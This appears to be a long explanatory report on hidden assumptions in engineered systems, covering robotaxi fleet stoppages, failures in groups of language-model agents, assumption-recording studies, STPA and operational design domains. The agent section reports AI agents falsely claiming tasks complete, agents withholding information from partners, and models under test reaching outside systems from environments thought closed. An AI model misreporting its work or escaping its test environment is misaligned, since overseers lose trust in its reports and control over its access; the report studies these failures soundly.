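The cause is still uncertain. Customer service told one passenger it was a network fault. A commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their minimal-risk response of stopping where they were. This is not an official finding. By early September, Baidu had not published the cause or described its repairs, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

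If the commentary is right, the two cities had different failures with a similar result. San Francisco's cars got into trouble gradually as a queue built up, and most drove on once an agent answered. A lost connection would stop cars immediately, and having more agents on duty would not help. Stopping is reasonable for one car that has lost contact, but a poor response when a hundred cars on a city's ring roads lose contact together. Nobody has explained why the rest of the fleet was apparently unaffected, and no published figure shows how many cars were on the road that evening.

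A draft Chinese national standard completed in June 2026 would require a car to handle the situation with its own onboard system if its connection or remote assistance fails. Chinese authorities began to authorise robotaxis again in July after a suspension of several months (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). Apollo Go returned to Wuhan's outer districts in August, away from the busiest streets.

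### School buses and the opposite error

Having a car move whenever it is in someone's way, an obvious fix after the blackout, can be unsafe. Waymo already had features of this kind, and in autumn 2025 they made its cars drive past stopped school buses. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, published the company's explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The features were supposed to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. They had caused no such problem before a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus with flashing red lights as holding up the bus. The car then drove on to get out of the way, although the law required it to wait.

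The features thus worked only if the prediction software did not mistake a bus letting children off for one about to leave. After engineers changed the prediction software, the error appeared in a part of the system that had worked until then. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all with the same fault.

The first known case happened on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company finished updating the affected cars on 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this behaviour. Austin Independent School District's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) reports 19 violations as of 20 November, though some may have had other causes.

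This fault affected cars at different times, as each met a school bus, so engineers could learn from the early cases and the company could correct it within weeks. In San Francisco, by contrast, service was suspended less than an hour after the number of requests surged.

### Further stoppages and the cities' records

The magazine *Fast Company* later examined hundreds of pages of public records from San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix. GSMinfo's *Погасли светофоры — и роботакси замерли*, a Russian-language summary, reports that San Francisco's bus drivers recorded more than 100 problems with Waymo cars and that the city's emergency department logs dozens of incidents a month. Cummings estimates that delays take about 20 minutes on average to resolve. During the blackout, six cars blocked an intersection at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square.

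Records like these are mostly complaints, so they can't show how often robotaxis cause trouble per mile or whether human drivers cause less. They do show that police deal with some of the trouble. In Austin, officers have learned to knock on an empty car's window so that it calls for support. Waymo told *Fast Company* that it had established closer communication with San Francisco's emergency officials (quoted by Wilkins in *Beta Tested*).

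The fleet has grown from about 2,500 cars at the time of the blackout to more than 4,000, and other events have stopped groups of them. On 4 July 2026, dozens got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display near the Golden Gate Bridge, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of charge and had to be towed. A car stuck in traffic can't reach a charger, and once its battery is empty, it blocks other cars. San Francisco now bars robotaxis from designated areas to keep them away from large events.

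Heavy rain caused another stoppage on 18 November 2026. Waymo cars blocked flooded intersections, and the company paused its service in San Francisco (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). The pause came months after a recall over flooded roads and a day after the state barred Waymo's cars from freeways.

None of these events tested the repair that Waymo made after the blackout, because the traffic lights had power. When more storms were forecast, the company responded earlier, taking its cars off the road at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before they could get stuck, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). City officials had been discussing the forecast with Waymo for days, whereas the substation fire had come without warning.

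## Groups of language-model agents: recorded failures

Agents built on language models use tools such as a file editor or a booking system, and they send each other messages in ordinary language about almost anything. A Waymo car at a dark traffic light, by contrast, asked remote staff only whether it could go. In a typical group of agents, one plans and divides the work, and others carry out the parts. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) mentions Amazon's Bedrock service as a commercial example, in which a supervisor agent coordinates specialised ones.

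An agent often knows about another agent's work only through the text it receives. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) describes several common arrangements. An agent may read a stored transcript of earlier work, or only a summary written by another model. With a summary, it sees only what that model kept.

The text that agents exchange is an interface, like a data format between two conventional programs. A conventional program usually stops with an error if it receives a word where it needs a number. A language model responds to any sentence, so agents can misinterpret each other's messages without producing an error. Most of the assumptions behind a message therefore stay unstated until something goes wrong.

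### One word with two meanings

Suppose an online shop uses three agents. The planner tells a coding agent to add discount codes to the checkout page, and tells a release agent to publish the change when it is done. The coding agent writes the code and sends the message "done", meaning that the code is written. The release agent takes "done" to mean that the code has passed its tests, and publishes it. Nobody has run any tests, and the new page gives every customer the discount twice, but the log shows the task as finished and promptly released.

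In contract terms, the coding agent guarantees that the code is written, and the release agent assumes that it is tested. An engineer who compared the two conditions would see the gap, but comparing the wording would not help because "done" stands for both. Adding a fourth agent for testing might not help either, because it will skip this change if its instructions are to test whatever is not yet done.

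*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a more ordinary example. A contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to Sydney the following week for a conference, and two nights in a hotel near the venue. The chatbot fills in a form and sends it to a second agent, which books the trip. The agents' assumptions are usually correct and nothing in the request contradicts them, so the booking goes through. The completed form may not show which details came from the contractor and which the chatbot inferred.

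*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examines handoffs in which an unresolved condition stays in the text but no longer works as a prerequisite. For example, "publish only after the tests pass" might become "tests still to be run" in a summary. The release agent then receives a status update instead of an instruction to wait.

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts and file systems in a live laboratory. In several cases, agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system showed that they had not. The researchers were partly trying to provoke failures, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often agents make false reports in normal use.

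*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) measured how the rate of false completion reports depends on the situation. When the researchers took away a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, the rate rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine deployments, although the task was no more complete than before. They made the two changes together, so the result does not show which mattered more. One possible explanation for the increase is that an agent with nothing left to do reports its own part as if it were the whole task.

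### What 1,642 traces contain

The best-known collection of such failures is in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). It contains 1,642 traces from seven systems. Each trace logs the agents' messages and actions during one run. According to the paper's conference listing, the researchers developed their labels by closely analysing 150 traces with the help of human experts. They identified 14 types of failure.

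The human labellers agreed well, with a κ (agreement beyond chance) of 0.88, but that figure comes from only 15 traces. A language model labelled most of the collection, and its agreement with the human labels was 0.77.

About 44% of the labelled failures concerned the system's specification and design, 32% coordination between agents, and 24% checking the result. Other papers often quote shares from an earlier version of the study, such as the 41.77, 36.94 and 21.30% given in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The coordination share fell by about five percentage points between versions, so the method is not precise enough to justify the decimals in the older figures.

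The shares also depend on how a labeller assigns blame. The shop's failure could count as poor specification because the planner never defined "done", as poor coordination because the release agent did not ask, or as poor checking because nobody ran a test. The study therefore shows that all three kinds of failure are common, but it can't show what share of failures came from hidden assumptions.

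Redesigning ChatDev, a system whose agents play roles in a software company, raised its completion rate on programming tasks from 25.0% to 40.6%. The improvement suggests that the way the agents worked together was part of the problem, but the redesigned system still failed most of the tasks.

### Two agents on one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) more directly tested the effect of dividing work. It used 652 tasks based on real open-source software, each with two features to add. In one condition, a single agent added both. In the other, two agents each added one in its own copy of the program, and they could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the two agents' changes and ran the tests for both features. The features were compatible, but in 77% of the tasks the researchers' own solutions changed the same parts of the program in conflicting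 ways, so the agents had to coordinate.

Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on communication, but pairs that could send messages did not succeed significantly more often than pairs that couldn't.

Messages between agents reduced the number of conflicts when the researchers merged the agents' changes. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 51.5% of the other runs. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines, but they were worse at agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines successfully but never discussed the values their code should use, and the combined program failed.

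Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 26%, the agents communicated badly, for instance by leaving a direct question unanswered. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had told its partner it would do. One agent wrote that it would add a check at particular lines and later reported the work complete, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner had relied on the report and could not see the first agent's copy of the code.

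In the remaining 42%, an agent had clearly described its work, but its partner proceeded as if that work did not exist. Clearer messages would not have been enough, since the partner had already received the information. The researchers suggest that part of the cause may be training that teaches models to distrust claims they cannot verify, but they did not test this.

In a small experiment with 46 tasks, the success rate fell as teams grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These tasks were evidently easier than average, so the downward trend is more informative than the percentages.

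### Requests that go unanswered

When agents in a group hold different information, the group depends on each agent answering the others' requests. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studied this in a game designed to make sharing as easy as possible. Ten copies of the same model played 20 rounds, and each task required information that other agents held. A public directory showed who held what, agents lost nothing by sharing, and every agent had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program completed about 204 tasks by requesting every missing piece, answering every request and submitting each task as soon as it was finished.

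Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many, OpenAI's o3-mini 50%, and the more capable o3 only 17%. To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system answered all requests automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it could request information and submit tasks. When the system made the requests and o3 only had to answer them and submit its tasks, o3 reached 15%.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that several capable models withheld information despite gaining nothing from it, but withholding may not fully explain o3-mini's results. In the ordinary game, o3-mini answered 95% of requests, yet it reached only 17% when the system automatically requested every missing piece from every holder. The volume of requests may also have mattered, as it did for Waymo's remote staff.

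The remedies differed by model. Explicit rules, such as sending information when asked, roughly doubled the performance of models that had been bad at carrying out the task. For models that withheld information, a small bonus for sharing worked better. The original instruction to cooperate did not specify how to do so or why.

### Groups that agree on a wrong answer

Some designers have several agents discuss the same question, hoping they will correct one another. Pitre and colleagues ran 7,300 such tasks, of which 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. They analysed the 3,211 failures that had lasted more than one round and found that the agents had failed to correct an error in 94.9% of them. A high figure is expected, because agents that end a discussion with a wrong answer have, almost by definition, failed to correct something.

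Of 500 successful discussions examined for comparison, 91.2% also contained at least one error, and faulty reasoning was as common in them as in the failed discussions. But the agents agreed too early in only 20% of the successful discussions, compared with 71% of the failed ones. Many group errors appeared in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers.

Increasing a team from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce failures. Larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often abandoned a correct answer that only a minority had given. Letting agents search for relevant documents helped much more, reducing the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Teams of copies of one model had more trouble recovering from errors than mixed teams, which is consistent with the correlated errors found in separate models.

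### Whether better models removed the failures

The 2026 studies show no sign that better models have removed these failures, though the evidence is incomplete. Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.16) between a model's general ability and its group's performance, but they tested only eight models, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tested 11 models from seven providers and found that pairs of agents with different information about a problem performed below the upper limit set by a single agent. Some pairs introduced facts that neither agent had been given.

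In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), most teams earned only about 6% of the possible score in both easy and hard settings. Larger open-weight models did not consistently do better than smaller ones. Stronger models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro did get beyond the basic tasks, so ability matters at least there. Sending more messages does little to make up for weaker ability. *AgentWorld* (2026) reports that GPT-5 Mini sent the most messages of four models, about 44 per task, but came third, with a success rate of 36%.

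Cemri and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, and Pitre and colleagues used mostly small or medium-sized open models. To isolate the effect of better models, researchers would have to keep the tasks and the group's design fixed and change only the model generation. These studies compare models at roughly the same time, which is weaker evidence about progress.

Adding agents can also increase the number of turns a task takes, even when it does no harm. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that one complex arrangement of agents needed 6.2 times as many turns as a single agent. Each additional turn is another chance for an agent to misread a message.

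### Messages with required fields

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends replacing free text with a fixed set of fields, having agents ask about unclear requests, and recording what each agent inferred as well as what it received. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) proposes a handoff record that identifies the sender, the recipient's role, the files concerned, the actual changes, the supporting evidence and any unresolved items. The recipient must check the evidence again before acting on it.

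In the shop, such a record would list the new code, contain no test results and show testing as unresolved, so the release agent would have grounds to stop. A field marked "tested" would still not show whether the tests covered two discounts on one order. As with any list of assumptions, somebody has to think of a field before it can be included. Required fields take little effort to add and still help, because an empty field is much easier to notice than a missing sentence.

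### An operating domain for general-purpose AI

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) makes a more ambitious proposal: to state in advance where a language model may be used, by adapting the operational design domain from driving. Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for its risks to be tractable to evaluate without such a domain. The proposed domain has five parts: the application, the people involved, the routes by which harm could occur, characteristics such as age or disability that the law may protect, and the organisation's assets. The model's developer or user would assess the risks separately for each application.

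One objection is that an open-ended assistant has no clear boundary. A car crosses a line on a map when it leaves its permitted area, but a conversation can move from holiday plans to the dose of a medicine with no change except in the words. Khlaaf responds by pointing to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design for particular requirements rather than vehicles in general. Likewise, developers should not assume that they must first evaluate a model for every conceivable task.

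This answer works well for a company that uses a model only to book travel. The maker of a general assistant would have to either assess a huge number of uses or declare most of them outside the domain, even though the model would still answer questions about them. Khlaaf's categories also predate the wide use of agent groups. They list many roles for people but none for another AI agent that sends the model its instructions, so a developer could complete the list and still overlook the meaning of "done".

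Developers can set a firmer boundary for agents with tools by limiting which computer systems they can reach, but only if the limit works. In 2026, OpenAI (in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*) and Anthropic (in a July disclosure) reported that models under test had reached real outside systems from environments mistakenly believed to be closed.

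## Surveys and field studies: how engineers record and search for assumptions

Studies of engineers at work give some idea of how often they write assumptions down and what stops them. Other researchers have developed and compared methods for finding unrecorded assumptions.

### Four components that did not fit together

In *Architectural Mismatch*, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995) describe building Aesop, a program for making software-design tools, at Carnegie Mellon University. They used four existing components: a database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces, a system for broadcasting messages between tools, and a generator of code that lets one program call another. The components had already been used in many projects, and each seemed to work in initial tests. The team expected to connect them in six months, with one person-year of work. It took two years and nearly five person-years,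 and even a minimal version needed about three minutes to start.

Some of the worst problems concerned control. Three of the components each had an event loop, the part of a program that waits for something to happen and then selects what to run. Each loop worked only if it was in control. The team had to work out how the graphical toolkit's loop operated and modify it to check for broadcast messages, but they ran out of time to adapt the code generator's loop in the same way. This conflict was the reverse of the hospital robots' problem, in which each robot waited for the other to act.

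Assumptions about data conflicted too. The broadcasting system sent everything as text because its makers expected tools to exchange files, but Aesop's tools mostly handled database objects. Translating between formats on every call to the database became the largest cause of delay. The database's designers also assumed that tools work independently, so the database blocked one tool while another was using the data. Aesop's tools needed to share work, so the team had to write software to coordinate them.

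Garlan and colleagues named this problem architectural mismatch and traced virtually all their difficulties to it. They did not blame the components' makers, because there was no established way to document such assumptions. A manual might list the inputs a routine accepts without mentioning that the component expects to control the whole program. The article covers one project, described by the people who ran it, so it explains how mismatch happens but not how common it is.

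In a follow-up with the same main title, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (2009) reported some progress. Shared frameworks and web browsers now settled many of these questions in advance, and early prototypes exposed others. But the paper still called the documentation of software architecture "impoverished at best". It also noted that systems increasingly change their components while running, so a mismatch can arise after deployment. Aesop's team had to connect the components and was almost certain to notice that they did not fit, but nobody has that job when two firms' robots meet in a corridor.

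### Who writes assumptions down

In *A survey on software architectural assumptions*, Yang, Liang and Avgeriou (2016) asked 112 software practitioners in China about the assumptions behind their systems' designs. The respondents considered these assumptions important, but only a few identified and recorded them, mainly because they lacked suitable methods and tools. They also understood the term in different ways, so two people who said they recorded assumptions may have meant different things. Of 134 studies of assumptions in software development published from 2001 to 2015, only 21 defined the term.

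More than half of the tools in the 134 studies support assume-guarantee reasoning, the formal method behind contracts. This method helps only after somebody has stated the assumption.

Yang, Liang and Avgeriou (2018), in *Evaluation of a process for architectural assumption management in software development*, tested their own process in two case studies. It helped developers make assumptions explicit and reduce the number of invalid ones. These results are encouraging, but two cases are few, and the researchers were evaluating their own work. *An industrial case study on an architectural assumption documentation framework*, by Yang, Liang and colleagues, found that the use of such a framework depends on the time and tools available, the size of the project and the number of assumptions. *Architectural assumptions and their management in industry*, by Yang, Liang and colleagues (2017), found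 that assumptions can become invalid, or valid again, during their life, so recording them once may not be enough.

Surveys are limited because people can't report an assumption they don't know they have. In *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) tried to get around this by asking 22 machine-learning practitioners about their own work, then having them think aloud as they analysed passages from the documentation of three language models. The researchers concluded that much of the confusion about assumptions arises because practitioners record them vaguely and treat them as separate from the reasoning they support.

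Mothilal and colleagues suggest treating an assumption as a premise and identifying the conclusion that depends on it. For the hospital robots, "the robot can safely wait, because whatever it meets will go through" is a much better entry in a list of assumptions than "people use this door", because anyone who buys a second robot can see from it what might go wrong.

### Requirements that fall behind the software

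Perception systems, which turn signals from cameras and other sensors into a description of the road, pose a further difficulty for carmakers and their suppliers because the software often changes faster than the documents. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. They call the accumulation of missing, unclear and outdated requirements "requirements debt".

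Suppose engineers extend a system that only detected objects so that it also predicts where they will go. The system now needs requirements for how accurate and how fast its predictions must be. If developers rely on these properties without writing them down, testers have no requirements to test against. New sensors cause a similar problem. When a new camera has a different field of view, engineers must recalibrate the software that combines the sensors' data. If they postpone this, the software still uses the old camera's calibration.

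Part of this account is the researchers' interpretation. The interviewee they quote about prediction lists the functions of a perception system but doesn't mention missing documents. Sixteen interviews also can't show what share of teams has the problem.

Confidentiality makes shared assumptions hard to study. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) is based on seven group interviews with 19 experts from five companies, but the researchers could not publish the raw interviews or details of how each company works. Outsiders therefore can't check whether two companies leave out the same condition. Interviewers can also hide disagreement when they try to prevent misunderstandings. In the interviews for *Setting AI in context* (2022), a study of how engineers define operating conditions, researchers gave participants SAE International's description of an operational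 design domain (ODD), so readers can't tell from the answers whether engineers normally use the term in the same way.

### STPA applied to one command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards, including those that arise when every component works. It is based on the idea that accidents can result from missing, wrong or badly timed commands as well as from broken parts. Nancy Leveson, who ran the 27-program experiment with John Knight, developed STPA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The *STPA Handbook*, which Leveson and John Thomas published in 2018, divides the analysis into four steps.

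For example, a robotaxi might stop at a dark traffic light and ask a remote agent for permission to go. The command to analyse is "proceed through the junction".

The analysts begin by listing the losses they want to prevent, such as a collision or a delay to an ambulance, and the hazards that could cause them. The choice of losses affects the rest of the analysis, because a team that lists only collisions has little reason to treat a stopped car as a hazard.

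Next, they draw the control structure, a diagram of the commands each part of the system sends and the information it gets back. In this diagram, the agent sends "proceed" to the car, and the car sends its request and camera images to the agent.

The analysts then go through four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

| Type of unsafe command | Example at the junction |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The agent never answers, and the car blocks an ambulance |
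| The controller gives it when it is unsafe | The agent says "proceed" while a cyclist is crossing |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent answers a request 20 seconds late, after traffic has changed |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The car keeps an old permission and uses it after stopping again |

Finally, the analysts look for causes. An agent might not answer because the request got lost, the agent closed it by mistake, or the agent is helping another car. The last cause reveals the assumption that an agent is free whenever a car requests help. Once the analysts have written this down, they can ask how many cars might call at once. A queue calculation can provide that number, which STPA does not.

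The analysts did not have to foresee a blackout, because a missing command is one of the four standard types. However, they are much more likely to think of an agent who is busy with another car if the diagram shows a whole fleet and one control room than if it shows one car and one agent. The example also benefits from hindsight, so it does not prove that a team using STPA before the San Francisco blackout would have found the problem.

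### Examining what passes between systems

Analysts can also start with the exchanges between two systems. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a method for a team of a person and a machine. The analyst draws each one's activities in a separate lane and marks every arrow that crosses between the lanes. For each arrow, the analyst goes through a general list of possible failures, adapts it to the application, and traces the causes and effects.

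The list includes questions about whether the same input always produces the same output, whether a small change in the input produces a large change in the output, and whether the machine indicates how certain its output is. It also includes the question of whether the person uses the output as the designer intended.

Larwood and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary airport where an AI system recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. The system could fail by repeatedly changing its recommendation or by giving one that a controller can't understand in time. The controller might then ignore all later recommendations or accept them without understanding them. In either case, the controller no longer provides the informed check that the designers may have counted on.

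The example shows how the method works but does not test whether it finds more problems than other methods. The method might also miss the hospital robots' problem. Those robots exchange no messages, so an analyst who draws arrows only for messages has nothing to examine. The analyst would have to treat one robot's detection of the other as an interaction.

### Comparisons with older methods

Several comparisons suggest that analysts find more hazards with STPA than with older methods. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a common older method, analysts list the ways each component can fail and trace the effects. They would probably consider a broken control-room screen, but they might overlook an agent that has not failed but has too many requests to handle.

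In 2012, Vincent Balgos, a master's student at MIT, applied STPA to a blood-gas analyser that its manufacturer had recalled. According to Leveson, a team had spent months on an FMEA and found 75 accident scenarios, while Balgos found 175 in two weeks. Nine of his scenarios could lead to the problem that caused the recall, a problem the FMEA had missed. But Balgos did his analysis after the recall, so hindsight may have helped him. Different people also did the two analyses, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

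The Electric Power Research Institute in the United States ran a fairer test on a nuclear plant design. Analysts used different methods, including FMEA and STPA, without knowing about an incident at the plant. Leveson reports that only the STPA analysts, two graduate students, found the scenario behind it. This is better evidence because the analysts could not have used hindsight, but it concerns only one incident, and Leveson has an interest in how STPA, her own method, performs.

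In a controlled experiment, Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner (2015) had 21 students analyse software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. The students used STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to its possible causes. STPA produced more software safety requirements than the other methods but took inexperienced analysts longer. Experienced engineers might get different results.

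Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues (2019) found less difference between FMEA and STPA, getting similar results when they applied both to the same forward collision avoidance system.

The number of hazards a method finds is a poor measure of its value, partly because the count depends on how finely analysts divide them. An analyst could list "the agent does not answer" as one scenario or split it into three, in which the agent is busy, on a break or logged out. Some hazards also matter far more than others. If one method finds 100 hazards that each cause an accident once in a billion hours, and another finds a single hazard that causes one once in a million hours, removing the single hazard prevents ten times as many accidents as removing the other 100.

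None of these comparisons shows that products have fewer accidents when their makers use STPA. To test this directly, researchers would have to assign projects to different methods at random and follow the products for years. Even then, serious accidents are so rare that a large difference might not show up. Blind tests like the one on the nuclear plant are more practical, and researchers could repeat them with many past incidents and different analysts.

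Two teams can also work separately to estimate how many hazards both have missed. Suppose team A finds 40 hazards and team B finds 30, with 20 found by both. Team B has found half of the hazards that team A found. If it has also found half of all hazards, there are 60 in total. The teams have found 50 between them, so 10 remain undiscovered. But this estimate is too low if both teams tend to overlook the same hazards, as the students in the 27-program experiment made the same mistakes.

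### Watching the assumptions that engineers find

Once engineers have found an assumption, they can look for signs that it is becoming false. In 2015, Leveson proposed leading indicators based on assumptions. A leading indicator is a warning sign that appears before an accident, unlike a lagging indicator, such as the number of injuries. Leveson's indicators show that an assumption has failed or is becoming less reliable.

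One of her examples comes from TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. Its designers required it to work for two aircraft approaching each other at up to 1,200 knots, because they assumed that each would fly at no more than 600. Recording this assumption along with the requirement makes it much easier to notice that a plan for a faster airliner is a reason to check the requirement again.

Leveson also recommends acting to keep an assumption true and preparing for it to fail. A robotaxi company could limit the number of cars per remote agent and give each car a safe way to leave a junction if nobody answers. It could also plan to review both measures whenever the fleet doubles.

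UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, uses safety performance indicators for a similar purpose. The developer writes a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. Each indicator attaches a measurement and a limit to a claim in that argument. If the measurement exceeds the limit, the developer has evidence against the claim, even if nobody has been hurt.

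If the company measures over a long period, it can miss a failure that affects the whole fleet at once. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 requests a day, and the safety case claims that agents answer no more than 1% of them late. If agents answer 1,500 requests late during one blackout, that is only 0.5% of the 300,000 requests made over 30 days, so the indicator stays within its limit. An hourly measurement would reveal the problem, but only once cars were already waiting. The number of cars per agent could give an earlier warning.

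*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports on a week of discussions among specialists from industry, universities and government. The participants did not agree on safety metrics for systems that use machine learning, and they wanted measurements to continue after vehicles enter service. They also considered it a critical problem that companies judge safety against operational design domains (ODDs) that are often poorly specified and inconsistent across the industry.

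## Operational design domains: writing limits down and noticing when they are crossed

ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, gives operational design domains (ODDs) a common structure. Without one, if every company describes its operating conditions in its own words, it is hard to compare two ODDs or notice that both leave out the same condition. The standard sorts conditions into scenery, environment and dynamic elements. Scenery covers roads, junctions and structures, including temporary ones such as roadworks. Environment covers weather, light, particles such as smoke, and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself, for example its speed. The standard divides each group into attributes narrow enough for an engineer to attach a value, such as rainfall of up to 10 millimetres an hour.

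OpenODD, a format from the industry association ASAM, uses similar groups and puts the domain in a form that both people and computers can read. It also requires the domain's writers to decide how to treat whatever they leave out. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) describes the format's two modes. Anything the domain does not specify is outside it in restrictive mode and inside it in permissive mode. Writers can set the mode for the whole domain or for each attribute.

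### A five-line domain

Here is a short invented domain for a robotaxi:

1. Roads: mapped city streets with a speed limit of up to 45 mph
2. Junctions: traffic lights, stop signs or no control
3. Weather: dry, or rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour
4. Light: day or night
5. Road users: cars, lorries, buses, cyclists and pedestrians

The mode matters for some situations but not for others:

| Situation | Restrictive mode | Permissive mode |
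|---|---|---|
| Snow | Outside | Inside |
| A horse on the road | Outside | Inside |
| A traffic light without power | Inside | Inside |
| Hundreds of other driverless cars nearby | Inside | Inside |
| No mobile coverage | Inside, in practice | Inside |
| No remote staff free to answer | Inside, in practice | Inside |

Restrictive mode is safer when a team forgets a value of an attribute that is already on the list. If the team lists the permitted weather and doesn't think of snow, snow is still outside the domain, whereas in permissive mode they would have to remember to exclude it. The drawback of restrictive mode is that a single horse puts the car outside its domain if nobody listed horses.

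Neither mode helps with the last four rows. A dark traffic light is still a traffic light, and another company's robotaxi is still a car, so both fit the list. The list doesn't include mobile coverage or staff. Read literally, restrictive mode would exclude every street where the domain doesn't specify mobile coverage, but it would also exclude every street with any other unlisted feature, and all real streets have some. In practice, people check only the listed attributes.

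Two of the missing conditions would be easy to add, since ISO 34503 has a place for connectivity and "traffic lights" could become "traffic lights with power". Staff and other fleets are harder to add because they are not features of a street. A line such as "no more than 20 cars on the road for each remote assistant on duty" would have addressed the queue for remote assistance in San Francisco, but the operator would have to check it before sending out more cars, because a car cannot.

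Felske and colleagues propose a way to find omissions in the operational design domains of farm machines. They start from a six-layer description of traffic scenes by the German project PEGASUS, which covers road layout, infrastructure, temporary changes, moving objects, environment and digital information. They add a seventh layer for the work process, which also sets limits on a farm. A combine harvester, for example, has to drive at a speed that suits the threshing. They then derive scenarios from the layers, check the written domain against them, and revise it as necessary.

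For the robotaxi, the layer for digital information might have prompted someone to mention mobile coverage, and the layer for temporary changes might have prompted a line about roadworks. But the check can only find omissions that the scenarios reveal. If the same team writes both the domain and the scenarios and never thinks of a second fleet, both will omit it. Felske and colleagues demonstrated the method on constructed examples, so it is not yet clear how many omissions it finds in a real project.

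### Adding probabilities to the list

A list records whether heavy rain is permitted but not how often it falls. Wiesbrock, whose example of cats and dogs showed how much a test result depends on the mix of cases, proposes a domain that includes these frequencies. He calls it a probabilistically extended ontology (PEON), where an ontology is a structured vocabulary of things, their attributes and their relations. His main example is a driverless train that has to detect obstacles on the track.

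The usual way to describe conditions that depend on one another is a Bayesian network, which has a table of probabilities for each condition. These tables grow quickly. If visibility depends on the season, the time of day and the weather, and each has five values, the table for visibility needs 125 rows. A sixth kind of weather adds 25 more. In a PEON, engineers specify only how common each value is overall, plus a function for each dependency, such as the tendency of summer days to be warmer than winter days. An algorithm calculates the full network from these and recalculates it after any change. Testers can then draw cases in realistic proportions and work out how many cases they need to support a given claim about accuracy.

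Dependencies matter especially for shared assumptions. In a blackout, neighbouring traffic lights usually fail together, and a model that treats them as independent greatly underestimates how often they fail together, as with the two braking computers. A PEON can represent this dependency if somebody thinks of it, but it assigns no probability to an attribute missing from its vocabulary. Wiesbrock also suggests comparing a PEON with real statistics, which could reveal a wrong frequency once the system is in service.

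According to Felske and colleagues, a NATO standard for off-road vehicles covers the probability that a vehicle can cross a piece of terrain, as well as whether the terrain is permitted. It also allows engineers to label terrain data as measured, inferred or notional. Such labels would be useful in a robotaxi's domain, because a reader could tell a rainfall limit measured on a test track from a guess.

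### How a system can notice that it has left

In the simplest check, the car looks up the speed limit on its map, measures the rain with a sensor and compares both with the limits in its domain. This works well for conditions the car can measure where it is, but the car may also need to know about conditions further ahead. A car travelling at 65 mph (29 metres per second) and braking gently at 3 m/s² needs about 140 metres to stop. If it doesn't recognise a lane closure until it is 100 metres away, it has to brake harder, change lanes or enter the closure.

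Outside feeds, such as weather alerts and lists of planned roadworks, can warn of a hazard before the car's sensors detect it. An operator can use them to keep the whole fleet away from an area. But a weather alert may cover an entire county when only one underpass floods, and a list of planned roadworks doesn't show that a crew started early. The feeds also have to reach the car or the control room, so relying on them adds the assumption that the network is working.

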